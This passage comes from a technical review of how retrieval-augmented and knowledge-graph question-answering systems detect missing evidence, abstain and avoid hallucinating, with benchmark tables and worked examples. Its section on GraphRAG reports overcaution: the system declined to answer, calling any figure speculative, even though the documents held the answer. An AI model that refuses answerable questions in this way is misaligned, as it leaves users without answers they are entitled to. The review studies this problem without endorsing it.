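| PubMedQA | 0.59 | Undefined |
| RealMedQA | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| MuSiQue | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The graph check did best on RealMedQA, which Julka had used to choose its settings. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it did worse than chance. An earlier version of that graph suggests a reason. The expected answer was unreachable in it for 71% of the questions the system answered correctly, but for only 45% of those it got wrong. The model must have found many of the correct answers in the passages or its memory, so a missing path was a poor sign of a wrong answer.

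Checks of this kind may also depend on the model. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a small graph linking each answer's claims to the retrieved text and measured how well they fitted together. Across 5,767 answers, a poor fit was a sign of hallucination for Llama 2 models, but the reverse held for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. This was a different kind of graph, but the result is a reason to retest a check before using it with a new model.

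The errors that are hardest to detect pass every check. When asked which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, Julka's system answered "Estonia" instead of "Belarus". The classifier labeled the passages as supporting Estonia, and the graph contained a suitable path, so both scores were 0.

Search agents that retrieve text make similar mistakes. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a method that makes several attempts at a question and chooses the one best supported by its documents. It chose correctly on 590 of the 616 questions for which at least one attempt was right. In 24 of the 26 failures, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Because the comparison includes only questions with a correct attempt, it doesn't cover cases in which every attempt repeats the same mistake.

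Some answers marked wrong in Julka's study may not be wrong. Of the seven silent errors that neither check flagged, two turned out on manual review to have ambiguous or disputed answers. Another question asks who created Mickey Mouse's spouse. "Ub Iwerks" was marked wrong because the expected answer is Walt Disney, although Iwerks is usually credited as a co-creator of Minnie Mouse. A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with 92% to 99% of the original judgements on each set of free-text answers, but it used the same expected answers, so it would not correct this kind of problem.

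### Requiring all three checks

Julka combined the checks into a rule that accepts an answer only if:

- its variation is no higher than the median for its question set;
- its passage score is at most 0.5; and
- its graph score exists and is at most 0.5.

A passage score of exactly 0.5 passes, so the rule doesn't require any passage to support the answer. On RealMedQA, 74% of answers had this neutral score, which means the decision depended mostly on the other two checks.

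| Question set | Answers | Correct if all accepted | Accepted by the rule | Correct among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedQA | 100 | 73.0% | 0 | |
| RealMedQA | 223 | 94.6% | 48 | 48 |
| HotpotQA | 238 | 60.5% | 6 | 5 |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 218 | 66.5% | 26 | 21 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 244 | 68.9% | 4 | 4 |
| MuSiQue | 94 | 39.4% | 2 | 1 |
| All | 1,117 | 69.7% | 86 | 79 |

The accepted answers were 91.9% correct, but they made up only 7.7% of the total. If the system abstained on everything else, its wrong answers would fall from 339 to 7, but it would also withhold 699 of its 778 correct answers, far too many for most uses. Julka instead suggests using the rule to mark a few answers as low-risk and handling the rest as usual or sending them to a person.

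The comparison with 69.7% also exaggerates how well the rule picks out correct answers. More than half of the accepted answers came from RealMedQA, where nearly every answer was correct. Randomly choosing as many answers from each question set as the rule accepted would give about 81% correct, so roughly half of the improvement comes from the mix of questions. The perfect score on RealMedQA is also less remarkable than it looks, since a random choice of 48 answers would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

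The rule still seems to help. Outside RealMedQA, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were correct, compared with about 24 expected from a random choice with the same mix. At the same overall coverage of 7.7%, the answer check alone gave 81.4% correct. But the numbers are small and come from one retrieval system and one old model. Julka warns against treating the clinical result as evidence of safety, because no human expert checked the answers.

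### Changing the search between samples

Another approach makes each sample test the evidence as well as the model. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, developed a method called R2C for systems that search several times before answering. After the system has answered, R2C goes back and makes one of three changes: it rewords a search query, tells the model to treat the evidence so far as unhelpful and search again, or has the model check whether its final answer meets the requirements of the question. The system then continues to a new answer. R2C repeats this and uses the share of new answers that match the original as its confidence score.

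On average, R2C retrieved 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other sampling methods. R2C had an average AUC of 0.82, more than 5% better than the best competing method, and needed about three new answers instead of ten. Using R2C to decide when to abstain improved the standard abstention scores by about 5%.

For the Osireion question, a search that excluded the material on Ramesses II might find Seti I, and the runs would then stop agreeing on the wrong answer. It might also arrive at Ramesses II again. Even if the graph lacks the needed fact, a change in the answer could show that the evidence was weak. The R2C experiments used text documents, so they don't show how well this works with a graph. Julka proposes a graph version that would hide the entity the search keeps settling on and then ask the question again, but has not tested it.

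## Graph retrieval and text retrieval compared when evidence is missing

Julka's graph system had a smaller share of silent errors than text retrieval (42% against 59%), but that doesn't show that a graph makes a system safer when the answer is missing. In a fair test, the graph would be built from the same documents the text system searches, the same evidence would be removed from both, and the prompt and language model would stay fixed. Wrong answers and abstentions would also be counted separately. No published comparison seems to do all of this. The closest ones suggest that a graph can help a system find evidence a text search misses, but they give little reason to think that a graph makes a model more likely to abstain when the evidence is still incomplete.

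### Text retrieval with insufficient context

Models that read retrieved text also answer questions that the text doesn't settle. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured this with 115 difficult questions. People checked the text supplied with each question and judged it insufficient for 52 of them. On those 52, five models of the time responded as follows:

| Model | Wrong | Correct | Abstained | Abstained when the text was sufficient |
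| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 4.8% |

Every model abstained far more often when the text was insufficient, so all could detect missing evidence to some extent. A better prompt might have lowered the error rates, since the standard one told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but didn't mention that they could decline.

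Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models abstain less. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. Much of that drop is appropriate, because the retrieved text was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison also needs caution, because the lower figure seems to cover all the questions, while the higher one covers only those for which retrieval failed, and these are probably harder.

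The same Google team has since built the idea into a product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient, lists what is missing and searches again. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while searching four document collections. Google, which sells the system, reports no results on unanswerable questions, so the figure doesn't show what happens when the missing fact isn't in any of the collections.

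### One graph used in two ways

The most careful comparison of text and graph retrieval dates from July 2026. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, started with a text search that returns three short passages. They had GPT-4o-mini extract a graph from the same documents and added it to the system in one of two ways:

- **Triples in the prompt.** The model receives up to eight triples along with the passages. The triples come only from articles that the text search has already found, so they add little new evidence.
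- **Passages found through the graph.** The system looks up the question's entities in the graph and adds up to two passages from other articles linked to them. The model doesn't see any triples.

All versions told the model to answer only from the supplied evidence or abstain. The main test used 50 "bridge" questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two Wikipedia articles. The question about Paris and the euro has the same structure, since a text search might find the article on Paris and miss the one on France. Jonah and colleagues called the evidence complete if the system had retrieved passages from both articles. These are the averages for four models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick:

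| System | Questions with complete evidence | Accuracy with complete evidence | Accuracy with incomplete evidence | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search | 22% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
| Text search plus triples | 22% | 97.7% | 37.2% | 50.5% |
| Text search plus passages found through the graph | 46% | 91.3% | 43.5% | 65.5% |

Adding triples to the prompt barely changed accuracy, but it lowered the share of answers that a judge model considered supported by the evidence, from 43.5% to 37.5%. This may mean that the triples encouraged unsupported answers, but 50 questions are too few to be confident.

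Using the graph to find passages helped much more, because it more than doubled the share of questions with complete evidence. Of the four models' 200 replies, 102 lacked both complete evidence and a correct answer with text search alone. With the extra passages, the number fell to 61. Jonah and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the maximum possible number of wrong answers given without complete evidence fell, but the actual number may not have.

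The extra passages completed the evidence for some questions, so the accuracy figures compare different sets of questions. The rise from 34.6% to 43.5% on incomplete evidence therefore doesn't mean that the graph made models readier to answer without support. The drop from 97.7% to 91.3% on complete evidence has the same problem, since the questions that moved into that group were probably harder.

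Some of the benefit might come from giving the model five passages instead of three. To check this, Jonah and colleagues used questions that compare two named entities, for which the text search usually found both articles. The extra passages raised accuracy on these questions by only one point, but accuracy was already 92% and had little room to improve. A text search that also returned five passages would have been a better control.

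### What answers without the evidence represent

With incomplete evidence, the text baseline still answered 34.6% of the bridge questions correctly. Jonah and colleagues call this a parametric floor, meaning the accuracy that the models can reach from memory. If the models did answer from memory, each of these correct answers broke the instruction to abstain. The other 65.4% of replies could be any mix of abstentions and wrong answers, so the models answered between about a third and all of these questions.

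Memory is probably the main source of the correct answers, but not the only one. Joren and colleagues examined answers that were correct despite insufficient text and found several other explanations. Some questions, such as which of two bands has more members, had only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time. In other cases the text supplied part of the reasoning chain and the model filled in the rest.

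With incomplete evidence, the text baseline got 71.4% of HotpotQA's comparison questions right, but there were only seven such questions. Guessing could explain much of this accuracy, since many of them offer a choice between two entities.

The definition of complete evidence also adds some noise because it includes any passage from the right article, even one that lacks the necessary sentence, and excludes passages from other articles that contain the answer.

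Jonah and colleagues contrast HotpotQA with PubLayNet, a collection of scanned pages from scientific articles. With incomplete evidence, the models answered none of the PubLayNet multi-hop questions correctly, which fits the idea that they had memorised Wikipedia but not these pages. However, the published averages imply that this result is based on only three questions. The difference between the datasets is plausible and would matter to an organisation with private documents, but the evidence for it is weak.

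### Damaged graphs and long answers

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) studied questions that need a paragraph-length answer, such as why Nixon resigned. Their benchmark, OKGQA, gives the model facts from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. FActScore, a scoring program, splits each answer into claims and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia.

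Without retrieval, 45% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported. The share fell to 31% with retrieved Wikipedia text, 27% with triples from the graph, and about 25% with either paths or connected subgraphs. The graph systems did slightly better than the text system, but they retrieved once, while the text system alternated between searching and reasoning. Sui and colleagues had also chosen questions that DBpedia could answer.

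They then damaged increasing shares of the graph in four ways:

- deleting links;
- redirecting links to the wrong entity;
- swapping the relations of two links; and
- replacing a relation with a similar but incorrect one.

Systems that used triples or paths got worse as damage to the graph increased, while systems that used connected subgraphs were less affected. At about 50% damage, the triple and path systems made more unsupported claims than a model reasoning step by step with no graph.

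Sui and colleagues conclude that graphs still reduce hallucinations when partly damaged, and they consider 50% damage unlikely in a maintained graph such as Wikidata. That may be true of false links, but missing facts can be much more common. In Freebase, 71% of people had no birthplace listed. Of the four tests, only the deletion test imitates missing facts, since the others put false facts in the graph.

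The test can't show whether text retrieval would have handled missing evidence better, because it left the Wikipedia text intact. It also doesn't measure abstention. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so a model that left out a doubtful claim would score the same as one that never considered it.

### An agent that answers more often with a graph

Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. It worked as an agent that could search repeatedly before answering. Their graph linked Wikipedia articles, sections and paragraphs instead of storing facts as triples. They instructed the agent to answer "unknown" if it couldn't find the information, then gave it 510 complex questions that the collection could answer. These are the median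 counts from three runs:

| Set-up | Wrong | Refused | Fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search | 84 | 363 | 58 |
| Text search plus graph tools | 191 | 177 | 142 |
| No retrieval | 301 | 35 | 174 |

The reduction in hallucinations described in the paper's title holds only in comparison with the model without retrieval. Compared with text search, the graph tools more than doubled the number of both wrong and correct answers, so the share of answers that were wrong stayed about the same (59% with text search and 57% with graph tools). These figures come from strict marking, which counts a list as wrong if a single item is missing. When Wedge and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the shares were 35% with text search and 39% with graph tools.

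The graph tools therefore increased coverage without making individual answers clearly more or less reliable. This result isn't purely an effect of the graph. The agent with graph tools could read whole articles, which doesn't require a graph, while the other agent saw only search results. Wedge and colleagues also changed the prompt to encourage efficient use of the new tools. Since all the questions were answerable, the results don't show how either agent would respond if the collection lacked the answer.

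### The same documents with a different prompt

The study by Amamou and colleagues comes closest to testing that case. They gave the same documents, which lacked the answer, to a text retrieval system and to GraphRAG, Microsoft's graph retrieval program. When GraphRAG used the text system's prompt, adapted slightly for a graph, it declined to answer less often than the text system did, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

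This is the best matched evidence on whether a graph affects abstention, and it slightly favours text retrieval. But it comes from one program and two old models, and GraphRAG's summaries may have changed the evidence in ways that other graph systems wouldn't.

The stricter prompt mentioned earlier reversed the result, making GraphRAG decline to answer more often than the text system. Amamou and colleagues didn't test the text system with that prompt, so the higher rate can't be attributed to the graph.

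### GraphRAG's requests for more information

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *REMINDRAG* that GraphRAG also had the opposite problem, often replying that it needed more information even though the source documents contained the answer. One question asked how long the architect José Luis Picardo had worked on projects for the Parador hotel chain before it went bankrupt. The correct option was 29 years, but GraphRAG replied that it lacked the records and that any number would be speculative.

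Hu and colleagues attribute such replies to GraphRAG's aim of keeping hallucinations low. They also noticed that the replies were more common with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-4o-mini. They don't count them, but the accuracy scores show how much the choice of model mattered:

| Questions and model | GraphRAG | Text search | No retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant facts in a long document, GPT-4o-mini | 26.0% | 36.9% | 16.1% |
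| Distant facts in a long document, DeepSeek-V3 | 9.9% | 47.0% | 29.5% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini | 58.7% | 58.8% | 40.2% |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Simple lookups, GPT-4o-mini | 22.0% | 48.0% | 18.2% |
| Simple lookups, DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 66.4% | 30.0% |

On HotpotQA, GraphRAG and text search were equally accurate with GPT-4o-mini, but GraphRAG was 34 points behind with DeepSeek-V3, so conclusions about graphs depend heavily on which model is tested. The long-document questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GraphRAG scored only 9.9% on them with DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that many of its replies were refusals.

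Some of those refusals may have been justified. The answer was in the document, but Hu and colleagues don't report whether GraphRAG passed it to the model. If it didn't, the model was right to ask for more information, and the retrieval step was at fault.

GraphRAG does not always respond this cautiously. With GPT-4o-mini and the default prompt, it answered most of Amamou and colleagues' unanswerable questions. Their graphs covered only five documents per question, while Hu and colleagues' graphs covered longer texts, and the two studies used different questions. GraphRAG does not seem inherently prone to either over-abstention or overconfidence.

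## Signals from the retrieved graph that decide when to abstain

A graph doesn't seem to make a language model more willing to abstain, but a separate program can inspect the retrieved graph and withhold the model's answer. GRACE's sufficiency gate and Julka's three-check rule work this way. Other programs measure how the evidence connects to the rest of the graph, train a small network to judge each answer, or return a set of answers with a guaranteed success rate. None of these methods changes the language model, and all of them can judge only what the search found, so a missing fact can mislead them too.

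### The boundary cut

Goswami (2026), in *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?*, tests whether an answer is more reliable when its evidence has few connections to facts that the system found but didn't use. In the main version, each retrieved fact is a node, and a link joins two facts that share an entity. The link has a larger weight if the facts are similar in meaning. The boundary cut is the total weight of the links between the facts used, *P*, and the facts left out:

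$$E=\sum_{i\in P,\;j\notin P} w_{ij}$$

The system abstains if *E* exceeds a threshold or if the search fails partway along the path, and answers otherwise.

Suppose the search for the Paris question returns five facts, and the system uses A and B to answer "euro":

- A: (Paris, capital of, France)
- B: (France, currency, euro)
- C: (France, former currency, French franc)
- D: (Paris, located on, Seine)
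- E: (Paris, twinned with, Rome)

With invented weights, the links might look like this:

| Link | Shared entity | Weight | Part of the cut? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | France | 0.5 | No, the system used both facts |
| A–C | France | 0.3 | Yes |
| B–C | France | 0.8 | Yes |
| A–D | Paris | 0.2 | Yes |
| A–E | Paris | 0.1 | Yes |
| D–E | Paris | 0.3 | No, the system used neither fact |

The cut is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the correct answer, mainly because the current and former currencies are closely linked.

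Now suppose someone deletes B, and the system uses A and C to answer "French franc". Only A–D and A–E still cross the boundary, so the cut falls to 0.3 and the system gives the wrong answer. The deletion both removes the correct answer and makes the evidence for a wrong one look more isolated.

### Results on the main benchmark

The main test used multi-hop questions from MemoryAgentBench, which measures how well AI agents remember facts from long texts. Goswami's system answered 100 questions at each of four text lengths and got 57% of the 400 right.

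Goswami compared confidence signals by ranking the answers from most to least confident and calculating the share correct among the top one, the top two and so on. The area under this precision–coverage curve measures the quality of the ranking. With 57% of answers correct, a random order would score about 0.57 and a perfect one about 0.89.

The boundary cut scored 0.785, and the best signal based on retrieval scores reached 0.736. Both rankings put failed searches last. The difference was 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.092). When Goswami rebuilt the graphs and repeated the comparison, the difference shrank to 0.027 and was no longer statistically significant.

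All 71 answers with a cut of exactly zero were correct. When a threshold on retrieval scores was set to accept the same number of answers, only 67.6% of the accepted answers were correct, and 14 answers were in both groups. Some questions appeared twice, so the 71 answers cover 65 different questions, and the true accuracy could be as low as 94.5%. A system that answered only when the cut was zero would withhold 156 of its 227 correct answers.

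Above zero, the size of the cut was much less informative. In the rebuilt graphs, the search succeeded but left some connected facts unused for 246 questions. On these, the boundary cut scored 0.600, slightly below the 0.630 expected from a random order. Ranking the 70 zero-cut answers first, the 84 failed searches last and everything else at random would score about 0.79 overall, compared with 0.782 for the boundary cut. The boundary cut was useful because it showed whether the search had failed and whether any connected facts were left over. The exact weights added almost nothing, since simply counting the links scored 0.783.

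### When isolation means a sparse graph

A cut of zero can mean that the system used every relevant fact, or that the graph has too few facts or links to reveal a problem. Goswami acknowledges that a zero means only that the local graph contains no unused candidate.

On questions about diplomatic relations from CoDEx-S, a benchmark based on a knowledge graph, the rules for linking candidates were so strict that each local graph had only one node or two unconnected nodes. The cut was therefore zero for all 287 questions, but only 24.4% of the answers were correct.

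In MemoryAgentBench, by contrast, the evidence behind every zero-cut answer had links within it. An operator could reject the diplomatic cases by requiring at least one such link, but this rule wouldn't catch the error in the damaged Paris graph, where A and C are linked through France.

Goswami also damaged the graphs deliberately. In one test, corrupting 5%, 10% and 20% of entity mentions, which could disconnect facts about the same entity, lowered the accuracy of zero-cut answers from 100% to 90.7%, 87.4% and 71.5%. In another test, deleting 10% to 30% of the links lowered the ranking score from 0.750 to about 0.72, while adding false links lowered it only to 0.743.

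These results support the concern about sparse graphs, but neither test removed a needed fact and then repeated the question, so they can't show how often a missing fact makes a wrong answer look safe, as in the Paris example.

The signal also weakened on other benchmarks. LongMemEval and LoCoMo test memory of long conversations.

| Benchmark | What the links represent | Random order (approx.) | Boundary cut | Best other signal |
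| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongMemEval | Order in time | 0.74 | 0.736 | 0.887 |
| LongMemEval | Similar meaning | 0.75 | 0.682 | 0.890 |
| LoCoMo | Order in time | 0.27 | 0.286 | 0.430 |
| CoDEx-S | Related entities and relations | 0.33 | 0.373 | 0.543 |

On three-hop MetaQA questions, the boundary cut was 0.023 better than the retrieval score, but the confidence interval (−0.068 to 0.104) includes zero. CoDEx-S and MetaQA are the closest of these tests to ordinary graph RAG, and the boundary cut didn't clearly help on either. However, Goswami could not reproduce the CoDEx-S result exactly.

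Goswami's explanation is that links need to connect facts that would support the same answer. Two events that happened on the same day may have nothing else in common, so a link between them adds noise. An operator can test a new graph by labelling about 50 answers and checking whether the median cut is at least twice as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. This test agreed with the full results 95% of the time, though Goswami chose the twofold cutoff using most of the same graphs.

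An operator can therefore calculate the boundary cut without labelled answers, but needs some to know whether to trust it. With enough labels, a small model trained on retrieval scores may do at least as well. One such model scored 0.814 on MemoryAgentBench, although its lead over the boundary cut was not statistically significant.

### A network that checks each answer

*KG-Guard* describes a detector trained on labelled mistakes. In the main experiments, Llama-4-Scout received a retrieved subgraph and either chose one or more of its nodes as answers or replied "unknown". The detector then checked each proposed answer in four steps:

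1. **Describe the nodes.** Each node gets a vector representing its name, with marks for entities in the question and for proposed answers. Each link gets a vector for its relation.
2. **Add the question.** The question becomes an extra node, linked to the entities it mentions.
3. **Pass information along the links.** A neural network called a graph encoder updates each node using its neighbours, and does this twice. The vector for "euro" can then reflect both France and Paris.
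4. **Judge the answer.** A small classifier combines the answer's vector with the question's and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

Because the links are labeled with their relations, the detector could learn that "former currency" does not answer a question about the current currency, a distinction the boundary cut cannot make.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting wrong answers. F1 combines the share of wrong answers that were flagged with the share of flagged answers that were wrong. PUGG is a set of Polish questions about Wikidata.

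| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Flag every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Ask the model ten more times and compare | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Text classifier trained on the same labels | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |

The detector has a large lead only on WebQSP. About 72% of the answers on CWQ and PUGG were wrong, so flagging everything already scores 83.5. F1 also hides how many correct answers a system would lose if it withheld every flagged one. These estimates come from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which don't fit together exactly:

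| Out of every 100 answers | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers before the check | 49 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers after the check | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Correct answers before the check | 51 | 28 | 28 |
| Correct answers after the check | about 45 | about 18 | about 11 |

On WebQSP, the detector would withhold about four-fifths of the wrong answers while keeping most of the correct ones. On PUGG, it would withhold more than half of the correct answers. A less strict threshold would keep more correct answers but also let more wrong ones through.

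Some of the detector's success comes from recognising difficult questions rather than checking the graph. A version given only the question scored 70.8 on WebQSP, 83.0 on CWQ and 81.7 on PUGG. Adding the graph raised the score by about 11 points on WebQSP but only 2 on PUGG.

The best detector also depends on the question-answering system. With a different system, GPT-5-mini beat the graph detector on all three sets, scoring 85.9, 88.4 and 90.5. The graph detector needs far fewer resources to run, but it requires thousands of labelled answers, and a new version was trained for each system in the experiments.

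### When the correct answer is absent

The *KG-Guard* data also show what Llama-4-Scout did when retrieval missed the answer. The abstention range of 35% to 57% mentioned earlier covers the training, validation and test questions. These are the test results:

| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with a correct answer in the subgraph | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |
| Abstained when it was absent | 39.1% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
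| Abstained when it was present | 3.6% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Wrong among the remaining answers when it was absent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong among the remaining answers when it was present | 38.7% | 42.4% | 42.5% |

The 100% rate follows from the set-up. The model could choose only nodes in the subgraph, so it couldn't answer from memory, and any answer had to be wrong if none of the nodes was correct. It gave a wrong answer to between 45% and 61% of the questions whose answer was absent from the subgraph.

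Missing evidence explains only some of the wrong answers, since about 40% of answers were wrong even when a correct one was available. The published results don't show how many wrong answers the detector caught when a correct answer was available and how many when it wasn't. A detector could do well overall by catching reasoning errors while missing many errors caused by gaps in the graph.

### Sending flagged answers back

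The system can withhold a flagged answer, or it can show the language model which answers look wrong and prompt it to try again. *KG-Guard* tested up to five rounds of this feedback, and most of the improvement came in the first.

| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer F1 before | 59.5 | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Answer F1 after | 72.5 | 71.7 | 67.2 |
| Exactly right before | 42.8% | 51.1% | 45.3% |
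| Exactly right after | 60.4% | 68.8% | 62.3% |

It isn't clear how this evaluation handled missing answers. After revision, 68.8% of the CWQ answers were exactly right, although the subgraph contained a correct answer for only 39.9% of the test questions. The model saw the same subgraph in every round, so revision couldn't have supplied the missing answers. The evaluation must have either left out questions with missing answers or counted abstentions on them as correct.

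If the evaluation left out questions whose evidence was missing from the graph, the gains apply only when the evidence is available. If it gave credit for abstaining, some of the gains may come from the model switching to "unknown", which is useful but different from correcting an answer. When the answer is missing from the retrieved subgraph, the system would need to search again or abstain, because any other node the model chose from that subgraph would also be wrong.

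### Answer sets with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers. The operator chooses a target, such as 70%, and the method guarantees that at least 70% of sets will contain a correct answer if certain assumptions hold. Researchers call this percentage coverage, but "success rate" avoids confusion with the share of questions a system answers.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, apply the method to paths in a knowledge graph. A small network scores each retrieved path, with lower scores for more plausible paths. The system then sets its threshold using calibration questions with known answers:

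1. For each calibration question, it records the lowest score of any path that leads to a correct answer. If retrieval found no such path, the score is infinite.
2. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest.
3. With *n* calibration questions and an allowed failure rate of α, it takes the score in position *k* as the threshold:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

For a new question, the system returns the answer at the end of every path that scores no higher than the threshold.

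Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and infinity. For a 70% target, *k* is 7 and the threshold is 0.60. If the Paris question has paths to "euro" at 0.30, "French franc" at 0.50 and "Seine" at 0.90, the system returns "euro" and "French franc".

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that changing their order would not change the probabilities. Drawing all ten at random from the same source satisfies this. The new question's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it has a 70% chance of being among the lowest seven.

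*Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, UAG, which uses conformal prediction to set separate limits for following a path, accepting a candidate and comparing it with the language model's answer. Lin and colleagues object that the limit at the first hop determines which entities the second hop can reach, so the later scores no longer meet the exchangeability assumption. They avoid this problem by calculating one score for the whole question.

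UAG partly addresses the objection by testing combinations of limits against the error rate of the final answer. But Ni and colleagues appear to set and test the limits on the same calibration questions, which could make the error rate look too low.

These are the results on WebQSP:

| Target | Lin and colleagues: success rate | Average answers per set | UAG: success rate | Average answers per set |
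| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 76.8% | 17.8 | 72.3% | 98.8 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 7.1 | 51.8% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 50.8% | 1.6 | 25.6% | 1.7 |

The new method gives much smaller answer sets at the 70% target. WebQSP questions have about ten correct answers on average, so a set of 18 may contain many correct answers, but it counts as a success if it contains at least one. On CWQ, the method reached 76.6% with 24 answers per set, and UAG missed the 70% target. The experiments didn't test any target above 70%, and 70% is too low for a hospital.

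The 50.8% success rate at the 20% target is suspicious, because with 283 calibration questions and few tied scores, it should be within a few points of the target. The test questions may have been easier than the calibration questions, which came from the training set, or many scores may have been tied. Here the system succeeded more often than promised, but with harder test questions it could succeed less often.

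### Why missing facts can break the guarantee

No threshold can produce a 70% success rate if retrieval finds a correct path for only 60% of questions. The threshold would then normally be infinite and the system would return every candidate, but 40% of the returned sets would still contain no correct answer. Lin and colleagues overlook this case in their proof because one step assumes a finite threshold.

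The guarantee is also an average over all questions. A system can meet a 70% target while failing on every question whose answer is missing, as long as those questions make up no more than 30% of the total. Deleting France's currency from the Paris example shrinks the set from "euro" and "French franc" to "French franc" alone, and a user might take the smaller set to mean greater certainty.

The system could abstain when no path passes the threshold, but this wouldn't help in the Paris example, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often it would help. An operator who wants fewer wrong answers on unanswerable questions would need to calibrate on such questions and choose a threshold that rejects most of them. This would provide a different guarantee and require a separate check for over-abstention.

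Changing the graph after calibration causes another problem, because the proof assumes a fixed graph and a search that always returns the same paths for the same question. Suppose a system has a success rate of 70%, and then an update deletes the only correct path for one in five of its successful questions. If nothing else changes, the success rate falls to 56%, but the threshold stays the same and the operator gets no warning. New questions about a poorly documented part of the graph could have a similar effect.

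Lin and colleagues also tested the method on much larger graphs, with about 245,000 nodes for calibration and 779,000 for testing. It barely met its 70% target, with a success rate of 70.3% and 27 answers per set. They built both graphs by combining the subgraphs for many questions and did not delete any facts, so this test doesn't show how the method performs when evidence is removed.

After a major update, an operator can recalibrate using new questions with known answers. This restores the guarantee for the new graph if retrieval still finds enough correct paths, although the sets may grow. For a graph that changes every day, collecting those answers could take more work than any other part of the method.

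## Training models to abstain

Training can teach a language model to decline to answer, without a separate gate or detector to decide whether its answers reach the user. The two main methods are fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for its own replies. Few experiments with these methods involve graphs, so much of the evidence comes from text.

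### Fine-tuning on example refusals

Each training example consists of a question, usually some evidence, and the reply the model should give. For "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?", three examples might look like this:

| Evidence | Target reply |
| --- | --- |
| (Paris, capital of, France), (France, currency, euro) | Euro |
| (Paris, capital of, France), (France, former currency, French franc) | Insufficient information |
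| (Amazon, flows through, Brazil) | Insufficient information |

Training adjusts the model so that each target reply becomes more likely after its question and evidence.

These labels depend on the evidence, but many researchers base labels on what the model remembers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to test the model on each question and make a refusal the target for the questions it gets wrong. Under that procedure, all three targets would be "euro", because almost every model knows the answer. A system that must stay within its graph needs labels based on evidence. *Purging the Gray Zone* also warns that models trained to abstain can refuse too often or still hallucinate.

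### The confidence at which abstaining pays

In reinforcement learning, a simple scheme gives α points for a correct answer, deducts β points for a wrong one and gives γ points for abstaining, with γ somewhere between −β and α. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{answer:}\quad & p\alpha-(1-p)\beta\\ \text{abstain:}\quad & \gamma\end{aligned}$$

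Abstaining becomes the better choice when *p* falls below the point where the two are equal:

$$p^*=\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer only if confidence is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
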